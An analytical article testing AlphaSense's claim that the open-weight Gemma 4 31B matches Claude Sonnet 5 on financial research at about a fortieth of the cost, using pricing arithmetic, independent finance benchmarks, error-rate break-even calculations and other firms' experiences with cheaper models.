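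Some of Gemma's hosts offer no caching discount. If Gemma's bill stayed at 1.5 cents while caching lowered Sonnet 5's, the cost ratio at equal token counts would fall from 15 to about 9, and Sonnet 5 would need more than four times as many tokens as Gemma to reach 40. AlphaSense may have left caching out of its calculation, in which case a firm that already uses caching with Sonnet 5 would save less by switching than the headline suggests.

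Anthropic also halves its prices for requests sent in batches for later processing. Batches work poorly for a search agent, because each query depends on the results of the last one, but they can work for reports that aren't needed until the next morning. Doubleword offers a similar discount on Gemma, charging $0.06 and $0.18 on its slowest service. A fair comparison would use discounted prices for both models or for neither.

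The comparison uses medians, but a firm's total bill depends on the mean cost per question. Suppose 200 questions cost 20 cents each and 45 long ones cost $3 each. The median is 20 cents, but the mean is 71 cents. Switching from Sonnet 5 to Gemma would save more than the medians suggest if Sonnet 5 had many such long runs and Gemma had few. It would save less if Gemma's searches were the ones that sometimes ran long.

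### Renting, self-hosting and fast hardware

At list prices, a buyer probably can't get Gemma's low cost and its high speed at the same time. A reader could easily assume otherwise, because Ackerson and Campos give the factor of 40 in the same paragraph where they mention that Gemma runs on Cerebras hardware.

Cerebras' page on the model gives two sets of prices. The price box lists $0.99 and $1.49 per million tokens, while a summary line lists $2.15 and $2.70. The lower pair also appears in pi.dev's late-July listing, *Gemma 4 31B IT*. Even at the lower prices, Gemma costs several times as much on Cerebras as on an ordinary host.

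| Gemma's input and output prices | Sonnet 5's cost ÷ Gemma's, with equal tokens | Sonnet 5's tokens ÷ Gemma's, for a factor of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| $0.06 and $0.18 (Doubleword, slowest service) | 35 | 1.1 |
| $0.10 and $0.34 (a cheap host in November) | 21 | 1.9 |
| $0.14 and $0.40 (a typical host) | 15 | 2.6 |
| $0.99 and $1.49 (Cerebras, lower price) | 2.2 | 18 |

Sonnet 5 is unlikely to have used 18 times as many tokens as Gemma, since even Opus 5 used only about five times as many as Opus 4.8. AlphaSense therefore probably either priced Gemma at an ordinary host's rate or pays Cerebras much less than the list price. A firm that paid Cerebras' lower list price and used 2.6 times as many tokens with Sonnet 5 as with Gemma would still save a lot, but it would find Gemma about six times cheaper rather than forty.

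The speed is well supported. Cerebras (2026) reported 1,851 output tokens a second, measured by Artificial Analysis, and said this was 35 times the speed of a typical host using ordinary graphics chips. OpenRouter's hosts ran at 22 to 235 tokens a second in November. Writing 3,000 tokens takes less than two seconds on Cerebras and about a minute at 50 tokens a second.

AlphaSense's figure of 10 to 20 times is lower, and Ackerson and Campos don't say what they compared. They may have timed whole tasks, including searches, which faster chips don't speed up. Cerebras also limits the model to 131,000 tokens at once for paying customers, about half of what Gemma can take in elsewhere. At 10,000 tokens per search, an agent that kept everything would reach the limit after about 13 searches.

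A firm can also run Gemma on its own or rented chips. It then pays no per-token charge, as Benzinga points out, but it pays for the chips even when they are idle. *Gemma 4 31B Serves at 23 Tokens/Sec on $2.80/Hr GCP L4s* describes a setup of two small rented chips that costs $2.80 an hour and writes 23.4 tokens a second. At that rate, writing 3,000 tokens takes just over two minutes and costs 10 cents, before counting the time to read the documents. An ordinary host would charge 1.5 cents for the whole question.

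Hosts can charge so little because they serve many customers at once on the same chips. A firm that kept its own chips as busy could approach their costs, and AlphaSense, with its 500 billion tokens a week, probably could. A small investment firm with a few hundred questions a day would probably do better to rent by the token, unless it needed to keep its documents on its own machines. The two-chip setup uses a compressed version of Gemma, so AlphaSense's quality score may not apply to it.

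### How much of a whole project gets cheaper

AlphaSense recommends Gemma for parts of a job, with a frontier model directing the work, so only part of the total cost falls. *世界上最有价值的见解并未写在公开网页上*, 赵 (Zhao)'s Chinese report on a podcast interview with Ackerson, puts the research stage at about 80% of the total cost of financial research. If that stage became 40 times cheaper and the other costs stayed the same, the total would fall to 0.2 + 0.8/40, or 22% of what it was. That would make the whole project about 4.5 times cheaper, before counting the cost of having an analyst check the answers.

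In that interview, Ackerson also used the phrase "up to 40 times" for a specialised search model that AlphaSense is training. The August article gives that figure as a target for the search model, whereas the Gemma figure comes from a test.

Gemma's price advantage was also larger in July than it is now, because Anthropic has since cut prices at the bottom of its range. Haiku 5.5 now starts at $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens. At those prices, a question with 100,000 input and 3,000 output tokens costs about 1.2 cents, slightly less than with Gemma on a typical host. AlphaSense's July table doesn't include Haiku 5.5, so it doesn't show how well the model would answer.

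## What other finance tests show

Other testers' results mostly put Sonnet 5 ahead of Gemma, but much of this evidence is indirect. Vals AI, an independent testing company, has run the two models on different versions of its finance test, and Artificial Analysis scores them on different versions of its general index. A Carnegie Mellon University team ran both on the same company filings, but it measured how much they agreed, not which was right.

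### When models find the filings themselves

Vals AI's *Finance Agent* (2026), now in its second version, has 450 hidden test questions about public companies. Each model gets two hours per question and the same six tools: a search of filings with the US regulator, a web search, a page reader, a way to query the documents it has fetched, a calculator and a share price history.

Three judge models, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, mark each answer against weighted checks. Some checks are "dealbreakers", which cover facts or figures that a satisfactory answer must get right. An answer that fails one scores zero for the whole question. Vals AI runs every model three times and averages the results.

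This marking widens the gaps between models' scores. Suppose an answer depends on five essential facts. A model that gets each one right 90% of the time will get all five right on 59% of questions, while a model that gets each one right 80% of the time will do so on 33%. AlphaSense's rubrics give partial credit, so the same two models would score much closer together on its test.

Sonnet 5 scored 53.9%, GLM-5.2 49.7%, Inkling 46.6% and Haiku 4.5 31.0%. AlphaSense had found these four within 0.05 of one another. Vals AI's final table for this version lists 81 models, but not Gemma 4 31B.

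Sonnet 5 also scored level with Opus 4.8 (53.9%) and GPT-5.6 Sol (53.8%), both of which clearly beat it in AlphaSense's test. AlphaSense's questions may suit Sonnet 5 less well, or AlphaSense may have run it with unfavourable settings, in which case Gemma tied with a weakened version of Sonnet 5.

The costs also differ from AlphaSense's. Sonnet 5 used about 388,000 tokens per question, the second-lowest count in the table, and cost $0.75. Opus 4.8 used 727,000 tokens and cost $4.22. Sonnet 5's token use evidently isn't high for every kind of finance research, so the factor of 40 may depend heavily on AlphaSense's harness and settings.

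### When the tester supplies the document

Vals AI's *CorpFin* (2026) gives models the text they need instead of making them search for it. It has 858 test questions about 43 credit agreements, which are contracts between large companies and their lenders and often run to more than 200 pages. Vals AI asks every question in three ways: with only the pages the model needs, with about 80 pages that include the answer, and with as much of the contract as the model can take in, starting from the first page.

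Some questions ask for a single term, such as a debt limit of 3.25 to 1. This can be hard to find because a long contract may have several similar tables, only one of which has the right figure. Other questions require a calculation or an opinion on whether a clause is unusual. A Claude model grades the answers.

Eight of AlphaSense's nine models appear in both Vals AI tests.

| Model | AlphaSense, relative quality | Finance Agent v2 | CorpFin |
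|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.73 | 53.8% | 64.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.60 | 53.9% | 66.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.46 | 58.6% | 73.2% |
| Kimi K3 | 1.44 | 53.1% | 71.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.34 | 53.9% | 67.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 1.31 | 49.7% | 66.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.30 | 31.0% | 60.6% |
| Inkling | 1.29 | 46.6% | 68.6% |

AlphaSense ranks the models in a fairly similar order to Finance Agent v2, with a rank correlation of 0.76, but its correlation with CorpFin is only 0.05. On CorpFin, GPT-5.6 Sol falls from first place to seventh, and Inkling rises from last to third. Eight models are too few for precise correlations, but these results show that a model that scores well at searching and writing up research may still score poorly at reading contracts.

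CorpFin also provides evidence on the open question about Sonnet 5's tokenizer. Sonnet 5 used about 132,000 tokens per question, compared with 79,000 for Sonnet 4.6 and 80,000 to 84,000 for GPT-5.6 Sol, Kimi K3, GLM-5.2 and Inkling. The increase from Sonnet 4.6 is larger than the 30% Anthropic attributes to the new tokenizer, so Sonnet 5 may also have received longer stretches of the contracts in the third setting.

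### The gap between Sonnet and Haiku

Gemma is missing from both tables, but Haiku 4.5 is a useful stand-in, because AlphaSense scored it only 0.04 below Gemma and Sonnet 5.

| Test | How the model gets its documents | Sonnet 5's lead over Haiku 4.5 | Lead as a share of the spread among the eight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaSense | Searches with AlphaSense Search | 0.04 | 9% |
| CorpFin | Receives them from the tester | 6.4 points | 51% |
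| Finance Agent v2 | Searches filings and the web with basic tools | 22.9 points | 83% |

The leads are in different units, so 0.04 can't be compared directly with 6.4 points. For a rough comparison, the last column divides each lead by the gap between the best and worst scores among the eight models on that test. This ratio is sensitive to extreme scores, and Haiku has the lowest score on both of Vals AI's tests.

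Sonnet 5's lead is smaller on CorpFin than on Finance Agent v2, as one would expect if much of weaker models' disadvantage comes from searching for documents. But Finance Agent v2 also has stricter marking and requires more calculation, so searching may account for only part of the difference.

Giving models the documents doesn't seem to fully explain AlphaSense's result. Models don't have to search in CorpFin, yet Haiku is still well behind, while AlphaSense's models had to write their own search queries and scored almost the same. AlphaSense's grading probably contributed, because a judge using a rubric like the published one could easily miss the kind of small factual error that makes a model lose all credit for a question in Finance Agent v2.

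Vals AI has also tested the effect of the search tool by giving models the same finance questions, once with web search from the model's own developer and once with a tool from the search company Exa. With Exa, Fable 5's score rose from 44.8% to 53.6%, and Grok 4.5's from 32.1% to 41.9%. This supports AlphaSense's view that better search matters a lot, but sharing a search tool narrowed the gap between the two models only from 12.7 points to 11.7.

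### Gemma's results at Vals AI

In April 2026, Vals AI tested Gemma 4 31B with reasoning turned on. It used *Finance Agent v1.1* (2026), an earlier version of its finance test with easier questions and fewer tools. The test had 337 hidden questions. A judge model marked each final answer for accuracy three times, and the most common verdict counted. One sample question is how much Netflix's share repurchases changed between the last quarters of 2023 and 2024. To answer it, a model has to find the monthly figures in two annual reports, add them up and calculate the change, a fall of 79%.

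Gemma scored 50.8% and Sonnet 4.6, the predecessor of Sonnet 5, scored 63.3%. With 337 questions, chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than seven or eight points between equally good models, so Sonnet 4.6 was very probably better at this work. On version 2, Sonnet 5 scored 2.9 points above Sonnet 4.6. Scores from the two versions can't be compared directly, but the two gaps together make it unlikely that Gemma would tie with Sonnet 5 when both have only basic search tools.

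AlphaSense could reply that its search system is what brings Gemma level, and that may be right.

Gemma took an average of 89 minutes per question on Google's own hosting, which would have been close to the two-hour limit in version 2. Faster hardware would presumably make it much quicker.

Gemma did somewhat better on tests that didn't require it to search. It scored 61.4% on MortgageTax, a Vals AI test on mortgage and tax documents, ranking 60th of 98 models. Opus 5 led with 72.1%. Gemma also scored 59.7% on the 80-page setting of CorpFin. That score can't be compared with Sonnet 5's 67.0% in Vals AI's main table, which averages all three CorpFin settings.

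### Scores on general tests

Artificial Analysis often replaces tests in its general index when they become too easy, which can change a model's score a lot. Gemma 4 31B scored 15 in the comparison with Sonnet 4.6 described earlier, but the same model scores 4 on the current, harder index.

Artificial Analysis' *Claude Sonnet 5 vs Gemma 4 12B* compares Sonnet 5 with a smaller Gemma on the same version of the index. Sonnet 5 scored 38 at its maximum effort setting and 23 with reasoning off. Gemma 4 12B scored 14 with reasoning and 9 without. The 31B model might score higher than the 12B model, but it would have to score much higher to match even Sonnet 5's lowest score.

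Sonnet 5's results depend heavily on its effort setting. It scored 24 at low effort, at a cost of $0.51 per task, and 32 at high effort, at $1.79. Maximum effort cost $5.09 per task. AlphaSense's readers don't know which setting Gemma matched.

Two of the component tests are close to an analyst's work. Gemma 4 31B scored 69.7% on AA-LCR, which tests reasoning over long documents, but only 6.0% on GDP.pdf.

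Artificial Analysis (2026) describes GDP.pdf as a set of professional questions about 100 PDF files with 4,592 pages. The evidence is scattered through text, tables, charts and footnotes. Experts wrote 1,275 criteria, about 13 per task, and a model passes a task only if it meets all of that task's criteria. GPT-5.6 Sol passed 28.2% of the tasks.

The strict pass mark makes Gemma's 6.0% look worse than it is. If the criteria were independent, a model that met each one 80% of the time would pass about 5% of the tasks, and one that met each 91% of the time would pass about 29%. So Gemma may have got most details right while seldom producing an answer without an error or omission. An analyst who checks everything could still use such answers, but sending them straight to a client would be risky.

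Gemma's result on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall, is more worrying. Gemma answered 19.9% of the questions correctly. On the rest, it gave a wrong answer 85.5% of the time instead of declining to answer. Out of 100 questions, that is about 20 right answers, 68 wrong ones and 12 refusals.

The models AlphaSense tested worked from documents, so they had less need to guess from memory. But when a question asks for a figure that doesn't exist yet, as the restaurant sample does, a model that rarely answers "I don't know" might give an old or invented figure instead. The restaurant rubric gives no credit for pointing out that the figure doesn't exist, so AlphaSense's scores may not reflect this weakness.

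### Both models on the same filings

The most direct comparison is *FinGREAT* (Mehra, Routledge and colleagues, 2026), which tested Gemma 4 31B, Sonnet 5 and six other models on the same 300 annual filings. Each model read the section where management explains the year's results, in pieces of about 4,000 tokens. It had to pick out every passage about a transaction and assign it to one of 11 accounting relationships, such as paying a dividend or borrowing money. The researchers turned reasoning off or set it as low as possible.

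| | Gemma 4 31B | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Passages picked out | 7,534 | 14,802 |
| Average per filing | 25 | 49 |
| Share that the other model also picked out | 74% | 38% |

Sonnet 5 found about twice as many passages as Gemma, including most of those Gemma found. When both models found the same passage, they assigned it to the same relationship 82% of the time, the highest rate of agreement with Sonnet 5 among the five open-weight models in the study.

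This part of the study has no answer key, so some of Sonnet 5's extra passages may be irrelevant. GPT-6 Sol picked out nearly as many, 13,571, which suggests that Gemma was missing relevant passages, though Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite picked out only 4,061. Finding fewer passages would do the most harm on questions that ask for everything on a theme, across a set of companies or over a period. Only 41 of AlphaSense's 245 questions are of this kind, too few to have much effect on a median.

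The second part does have an answer key, made by an accounting professor and two doctoral candidates who labelled 483 passages. The models had to choose the right relationship for each passage. The models tested included Sonnet 5's successor but not Sonnet 5.

| Type of relationship | Gemma 4 31B | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash flow | 75.4% | 78.5% | 87.7% |
| Net income | 87.4% | 87.4% | 92.0% |
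| Equity | 87.8% | not compared here | 93.6% |
| All passages | 83.0% | 84.5% | 91.3% |

Gemma was about as accurate as Haiku 4.5. Their scores differed by 1.5 points on 483 passages, which could easily be chance. AlphaSense also found the two models close. Haiku scored 31.0% on Finance Agent v2, so if Gemma resembles Haiku more generally, it might also do poorly without AlphaSense Search. That comparison is loose, though, because classifying a short passage takes much less skill than a long search.

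Gemma made more errors on financing cash flows than on any other relationship. It got 53.7% of those passages right, while Sonnet 5.5 got 80.5%. Accountants consulted by Mehra and colleagues suggested that varied wording may be part of the problem. One company may call a payment a "dividend" while another calls it a "distribution". The 12-billion-parameter Gemma scored 83.2% overall, slightly more than the 31B model.

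### Calculations and spreadsheets

Finance Agent v2 shows how much harder financial modelling is than the research in AlphaSense's test. The best score was 84.8% on earnings analysis and 83.4% on summarising and comparing filings, but 34.5% on financial modelling.

Vals AI compares two models on one question that asks for a discounted cash flow valuation. Opus 4.7 took 12 turns and passed most of the checks. The much smaller GPT-5.4 Nano took 34 turns, mostly doing one calculation at a time, and failed most of the checks with figures that were close but not accurate enough. A written summary can still be useful with small errors like these, but in a valuation they affect every later step.

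*BIGFINANCEBENCH* (Wang, Meinhardt and colleagues, 2026) also tests multi-step calculations. Most of the researchers work for Rogo, which has its own financial research agent. Finance professionals, mainly current and former investment bankers and private equity investors, wrote the 928 questions, and judges grade all the steps in each answer as well as the result.

One question asks how fast Udemy's recurring revenue from business customers will grow. The model must start with $527.2 million, keep 97% of it, add $25 million from new customers and get 1.74% growth. A model whose only mistake was looking up the wrong retention rate would lose 24 points, because every later number would be wrong, and keep six for its starting figures and formulas.

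The best system earned 58.8% of the points, and no system got more than 45% of the final answers right. When Wang and colleagues looked only at attempts that had found all the right inputs and definitions, most models scored similarly on the calculations, even though calculation had initially seemed to be their weakest area. The stronger models differed mainly in finding all the right inputs and definitions more often. This fits AlphaSense's argument that finding the right evidence is the main difficulty, although some models still did this better than others with identical tools.

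Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 scored within 0.3 points of one another, but each did best on about a third of the questions, and they were strong at different kinds of work. Gemma and Sonnet 5 could also have similar overall scores but different strengths.

Vals AI's Earnings Modeling Bench tests financial modelling in Excel. On its first version, Vals AI reported scores of 22.7% for Haiku 4.5, 75.7% for Sonnet 5.5, and 65.5% for MiMo V2.6 Flash, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Xiaomi. MiMo was about ten points behind Sonnet 5.5 on this test but only two points behind it on Finance Agent v2. These comparisons don't include Gemma or Sonnet 5, and there is little reason to expect the two to tie on spreadsheet work too.

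### Newer models

Sonnet 5.5 scored 58.1% on Finance Agent v2, 4.2 points more than Sonnet 5. The two models have the same token prices, but Sonnet 5.5 used seven times as many tokens and cost $6.39 per question, more than eight times as much. Vals AI ran it at maximum effort, so a lower setting would probably narrow both differences. Haiku 5.5, Anthropic's smallest current model, scored 54.1% at $1.64 per question. That is level with Sonnet 5, whereas Haiku 4.5 had been far behind.

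| Model on Finance Agent v2 | Score | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 58.1% | $6.39 |
| MiMo V2.6 Flash | 56.3% | $0.07 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 54.1% | $1.64 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 53.9% | $0.75 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 48.6% | $0.75 |

Of the models in this test, Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3.8-27B is the closest in size to Gemma 4 31B. It scored 5.4 points lower than Sonnet 5. It cost the same as Sonnet 5 because it used about 2.7 times as many tokens.

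MiMo V2.6 Flash's result is better support for AlphaSense's broader claim. The model scored slightly higher than Sonnet 5 at less than a tenth of the cost, on a strictly marked test that used a different search system. So an open-weight model can match Sonnet 5 on demanding finance research for much less money, though Gemma might not.

Vals AI has since moved to version 2.1, with new judges and revised questions and rubrics. The open-weight MiniMax-M3 scored 48.3% on version 2 and 54.3% on version 2.1, so newer results look better partly because the test changed. On version 2.1, the open-weight Inkling 2 Small scored 67.5%, close to Claude Fable 5.2 at 69.5%. Inkling 2 Mini, which has 26 billion parameters and can run on a laptop, scored 56.5%, just above OpenAI's proprietary GPT-6.1 Terra at 56.0%.

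## When an equal score justifies the cheaper model

A buyer who sees Gemma and Sonnet 5 level in AlphaSense's table might conclude that the cheaper model is the obvious choice. That conclusion depends on five premises:

1. Gemma's answers are as good as Sonnet 5's on the questions AlphaSense tested.
2. The buyer's own questions resemble those.
3. The buyer has a search system about as good as AlphaSense's.
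4. The charge for the model is a meaningful part of what an answer costs.
5. Gemma's rare errors are no worse than Sonnet 5's, or someone catches them.

### Whether the tie carries over to the buyer

The main objection to the claim of equal quality is that 245 questions are too few to rule out Gemma being slightly worse, and the models judging the answers may miss wrong figures. Ackerson partly addressed the second concern in the podcast interview that 赵 reported, saying that AlphaSense employs financial analysts to spot-check its automated marking, but didn't say how often the analysts agree with it. A buyer could accept slightly less detailed answers at this price, though more wrong numbers would be harder to accept.

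The buyer's questions may also differ from AlphaSense's, and the best way to check whether the result still holds is a small test. Suppose analysts paid $100 an hour mark both models' answers to 200 of the buyer's own questions, at five minutes an answer. Their time costs about $3,300, far more than running the models. If switching then saves 39 cents a question, the buyer recovers the cost of the test after roughly 8,800 questions.

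Search is a bigger obstacle. With only basic tools, Gemma was 12.5 points behind Sonnet 5's predecessor in Vals AI's test. AlphaSense's customers have the right search system, but they pay AlphaSense through subscriptions and credits, so any saving on models goes to AlphaSense first. AlphaSense itself therefore best meets this premise. Other firms would have to build or buy good search before they could rely on the equal score.

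### What 39 cents is worth

Suppose a question costs 40 cents with Sonnet 5 and 1 cent with Gemma, round numbers chosen to match the factor of 40. The saving of 39 cents pays for 14 seconds of an analyst's time at $100 an hour. If Gemma's answer takes the analyst 15 seconds longer to check, the extra time costs more than the saving.

Errors can cancel it too. The break-even point is

extra error rate = saving per question / average cost of an error

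If an uncaught error costs $50, the result is 0.39 / 50, or about 0.8 percentage points.

| Average cost of an error | Extra error rate that cancels the saving |
|---|---|
| $1 (someone dismisses a false alert) | 39 points |
| $8.33 (an analyst spends five minutes fixing it) | 4.7 points |
| $50 | 0.8 points |
| $1,000 | 0.04 points |

AlphaSense's test is far too small to detect a difference of 0.8 points, or two questions out of 245. If one model made serious errors on 5% of questions and the other on 5.8%, a tester would need about 12,500 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, assuming the two models' errors were unrelated.

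This doesn't show that Gemma makes more errors. If it makes fewer, the same arithmetic favours it. If analysts check the answers, catching nine errors in ten and spending five minutes on each one caught, the average error costs $12.50 instead of $50. Gemma is then still cheaper overall if its error rate is less than 3.1 percentage points above Sonnet's.

But checking is expensive compared with either model. In the same interview, Ackerson cited a leading AI laboratory's error rates of 5% to 9% on market data and called them unacceptable to any serious investment professional. A firm that agrees will check every important answer, whichever model it uses. A five-minute check costs about 21 times what the firm saves on each question by using Gemma. For an analyst who asks 30 questions a day, the saving is less than $12 a day, so the quality of the answers should decide the choice.

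### When the charge decides whether to ask at all

The price difference matters much more when software submits the questions. If an investment firm checked 10,000 companies every night, with 20 questions about each, the 200,000 questions would cost $80,000 a night with Sonnet 5 and $2,000 with Gemma.

Most of the answers will be "nothing new". If one in 1,000 is worth $100 to the firm, the average answer is worth 10 cents and the night's work is worth $20,000. The firm would lose $60,000 a night with Sonnet 5 and gain $18,000 with Gemma, so it would ask the questions only if it had a cheap model.

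Errors don't become less costly per question as volume grows. If each uncaught error cost $50, an error rate 0.8 points higher would still cancel the saving. Cheaper models therefore suit large automatic jobs where a typical mistake does little harm, or where something checks the important results. If Gemma flagged 1% of its answers as important, the firm could have Sonnet 5 repeat those 2,000 questions for $800. That would catch false alarms, but not important news that Gemma had missed.

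AlphaSense's agents may currently reconstruct a company's supply chain from hundreds of documents each time a user asks about it. Ackerson and Campos want to prepare this information in advance, along with the main arguments for and against each company's shares, and update it as new documents arrive. The agents would then use tokens only to process what had changed.

Other companies already have jobs large enough for the price to matter. Intercom, which makes customer service software, was spending $250,000 a month on a single summarising task with a GPT model, according to *How Intercom Cut $250K/Month by Ditching GPT for Qwen* (Bronsdon, 2026). It switched to a 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen, Alibaba's open-weight model, which it had trained further for the task. Summarising the same kind of text repeatedly is easier for a small model than open-ended research.

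Cheaper models don't necessarily reduce a firm's AI spending. Mills (2026) reports in *Cheap, powerful models are the new AI frontier* that falling prices are increasing use. For example, a firm that adopts the nightly check spends $2,000 a night that it wasn't spending before. That is a good use of money if the answers are worth $20,000, but it still adds to the AI budget.

### How errors add up over many steps

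An agent that is 95% accurate at each step will finish ten steps without an error about 60% of the time (0.95^10). Ackerson and Campos call this "coin-toss accuracy", but it would take 13 or 14 steps to fall to 50%. They are right that accuracy falls as steps are added, and an agent would need to be 99.5% accurate at each step to finish ten without an error 95% of the time.

The 60% assumes that errors are independent, with a mistake equally likely on every task. In practice, errors often cluster on certain tasks. Suppose a model gets every step right on nine tasks in ten, but only half the steps right on the tenth, perhaps because the company has an unusual financial year. It still averages 95% per step but completes about 90% of tasks without an error.

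Accuracy can also fall as a task goes on, for instance because the model has more text to read at each step. If accuracy starts at 95% and drops by one percentage point with each step, the model completes only 37% of ten-step tasks without an error.

If the harness or a person catches and fixes four out of five errors along the way, accuracy rises from 95% to 99% per step and from 60% to 90% over ten steps. The model can also recover from some mistakes on its own, for example by trying another search when one returns nothing useful. A wrong figure carried into a valuation is much more dangerous, because the later numbers still look reasonable.

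Small differences between models also grow over multiple steps. If the steps are independent, a model that gets each one right 94% of the time completes 54% of ten-step tasks, compared with 60% for a model that is right 95% of the time. If the cheaper model saves 39 cents per step, it saves $3.90 per task. The extra failures cost an average of about $3 per task if a failed task costs $50, and about $30 if it costs $500.

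In a forum post, Stakenborg argues that an agent's cost per successful task grows exponentially with the task's length, so lower prices do little to extend the range of tasks worth giving it. Suppose a cheap model is right on 95% of steps, a model that costs 40 times as much is right on 99%, and someone spots each failed attempt and starts again. On a ten-step task, the cheap model needs 1.7 attempts on average and the expensive one needs 1.1, so the cheap model costs far less per success. At about 90 steps the two cost the same per success, and beyond that the expensive model is cheaper. The 90-step figure assumes that steps fail independently and checking is free, neither of which is realistic, but the pattern explains why a firm might use a cheap model for look-ups and an expensive one for long projects.

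### Gemma as a helper, and a search model of AlphaSense's own

AlphaSense recommends much the same division, with a frontier model leading the work and delegating parts of it to Gemma. VentureBeat reported in 2025 that the company was already running Meta's open-weight Llama models on Cerebras hardware for high-volume tasks.

In the restaurant question, the lead model could send each of seven helpers to find one chain's sales figures. Each helper would search, read the results and return a short passage with its source. The lead model would then compare the passages, identify any gaps and write the table.

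If each of the seven helpers reads 50,000 tokens, together they cost about 5 cents at a typical price for Gemma. Opus 4.8, as the lead model, adds 12.5 cents if it reads 10,000 tokens of their findings and writes 3,000. It would cost about $1.83 if it read everything itself, so delegation cuts the cost to about a tenth, most of which comes from the lead model.

The lead model can't use a passage that its helper didn't return. Gemma found far fewer passages than Sonnet 5 in Mehra and colleagues' study, so it is probably safer to give Gemma only narrow look-ups. AlphaSense hasn't published a score for a frontier model with Gemma as its helper. The score of 1.34 is for Gemma doing the whole job alone, which is probably harder than being a helper.

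AlphaSense also plans to replace general models with its own for collecting documents. It is training the model by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries a search, judges score the evidence against a rubric, and training makes successful kinds of search more likely. The company can draw on millions of past searches. It wants the model to plan queries, use the search tools, track what it has covered and assess what it has found. AlphaSense aims to match the quality of routing at up to 40 times lower cost.

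The gaps in the published rubric would matter more in training than in testing. A model trained on the rubric alone could learn to fetch too much, as Opus 5 does, and to keep looking for figures that don't exist yet. AlphaSense could prevent both by adding a penalty for token use and a reward for stopping at the right time, but it hasn't said whether it does. It would also need to test the finished model on questions and judges not used in training.

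AlphaSense doesn't appear to have released the model by early December 2026, but similar projects suggest that the plan is realistic. Databricks, a data software company, trained a search model that adjusts the number of searches to each question. *Databricks-trained AI agents match Claude and GPT-5.6 Luna's answer quality* (Kerner, 2026) reports that it matched Sonnet 5's quality in half the time. *DR Tulu 2* (Chen, Faria and colleagues) describes a research agent with 4 billion parameters, trained on simulated searches in finance, science and general topics. It performed about as well as general models nearly 100 times its size.

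### What other firms did in 2026

Samaya reported a result much like the one AlphaSense is aiming for. Its system, which combines custom models with its search engine and data index, scored 50.8% on its FrontierFinance test at about a quarter of the cost of Claude Fable 5, which scored 49.2%. Samaya counts only the charge for the main model in each system, so the comparison may leave out part of what Samaya's system costs to run. The 1.6-point lead is also small for a test with so many disputed answer keys.

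In the same test, the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 40.5%, compared with 45.0% for Opus 4.8 and 43.5% for GPT-5.5, at 26% of the cost. As with Gemma, whether to choose the cheaper model depends on how much harm errors would do.

The hedge fund Bridgewater wanted a model for a narrower task: filtering what investors read, for example by deciding whether a central bank document hints at the direction of interest rates. In *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks* (Su, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), five leading models averaged about 48% accuracy with simple instructions and 74% to 78% with instructions written by experts. Bridgewater's investors wanted at least 80% before they would trust a system in their daily work. Paying for the strongest general model would not have solved this problem. A model that Bridgewater trained on its experts' labels did better than every frontier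 model it tested, at a fraction of their cost. The work was a collaboration with Thinking Machines, which sells the training service Bridgewater used.

Harvey, which sells AI agents to lawyers, changed models under more pressure. *AI model costs are pushing startups towards cheaper open weights* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the company's gross margin fell from about 50% at the start of the year to minus 50% by June, as customers used its agents more. In August Harvey released a model built on the open-weight Kimi K3, and its margin became positive again. Harvey made other changes at the same time, so the new model may account for only part of the recovery. Anthropic has since pointed out to investors that Harvey still needs Opus for its hardest tasks.

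Uber's experience suggests that a firm should look for waste before it changes models. *Uber cuts AI costs even as usage jumps* (Mills, 2026) reports that Uber's requests to AI agents grew more than ninefold from February, while its total AI spending stayed stable from April. Uber sends small tasks to cheaper models, and its technology chief says trials of open-weight models helped lower its bills. But Uber's cost per 1,000 requests with the same model also fell by nearly 34% from its peak. Uber had limited the length of sessions, shown engineers what each session was costing, and kept text in the cache for an hour instead of five minutes.

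### Other reasons to choose open weights, and when to pay more

One advantage of open weights doesn't depend on list prices: a firm can train them on examples of its own judgement and keep the result, as Bridgewater did. The gain may be modest where the original model is already good. Paper Instruments' *Ultramarine 1 Flash* (2026) reports that further training improved the open-weight GLM-5.3 Flash by an average of 4.1 points on six tests of professional work, including finance. On the company's own tasks, the new model beat Claude Fable 5 and cost $0.13 a task, compared with $8.19 for Fable, though Fable's maximum effort setting inflates the difference in cost.

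Another reason is control of data, since a bank that runs Gemma on its own machines doesn't have to send its questions or unpublished documents to a model provider. In *The Agentic Enterprise*, Ackerson (2026) warns that a firm that sends all its work through one provider may be teaching that provider how it makes decisions. A contract can forbid the provider from learning this way, and Ackerson recommends using several models, which needn't be open. But a firm that runs open weights on its own hardware doesn't have to rely on the contract, though it may pay more than a shared host would charge.

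A provider also can't withdraw weights that a firm has already downloaded. Constantin cites OpenAI's move to end its contract with the coding company Cursor after SpaceX bought it. A firm that has spent months testing a model and adjusting its harness has good reason to want the model to stay available.

GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 4.8 both gave better answers than Gemma and Sonnet in AlphaSense's test, so Gemma isn't the best choice for every question. If one of the stronger models costs a dollar more per question than Gemma, it pays for itself when the better answer saves 36 seconds of an analyst's time at $100 an hour. That saving is plausible when the analyst will read the answer closely and act on it. An analyst preparing a recommendation should probably skip both Gemma and Sonnet and pay for a stronger model.
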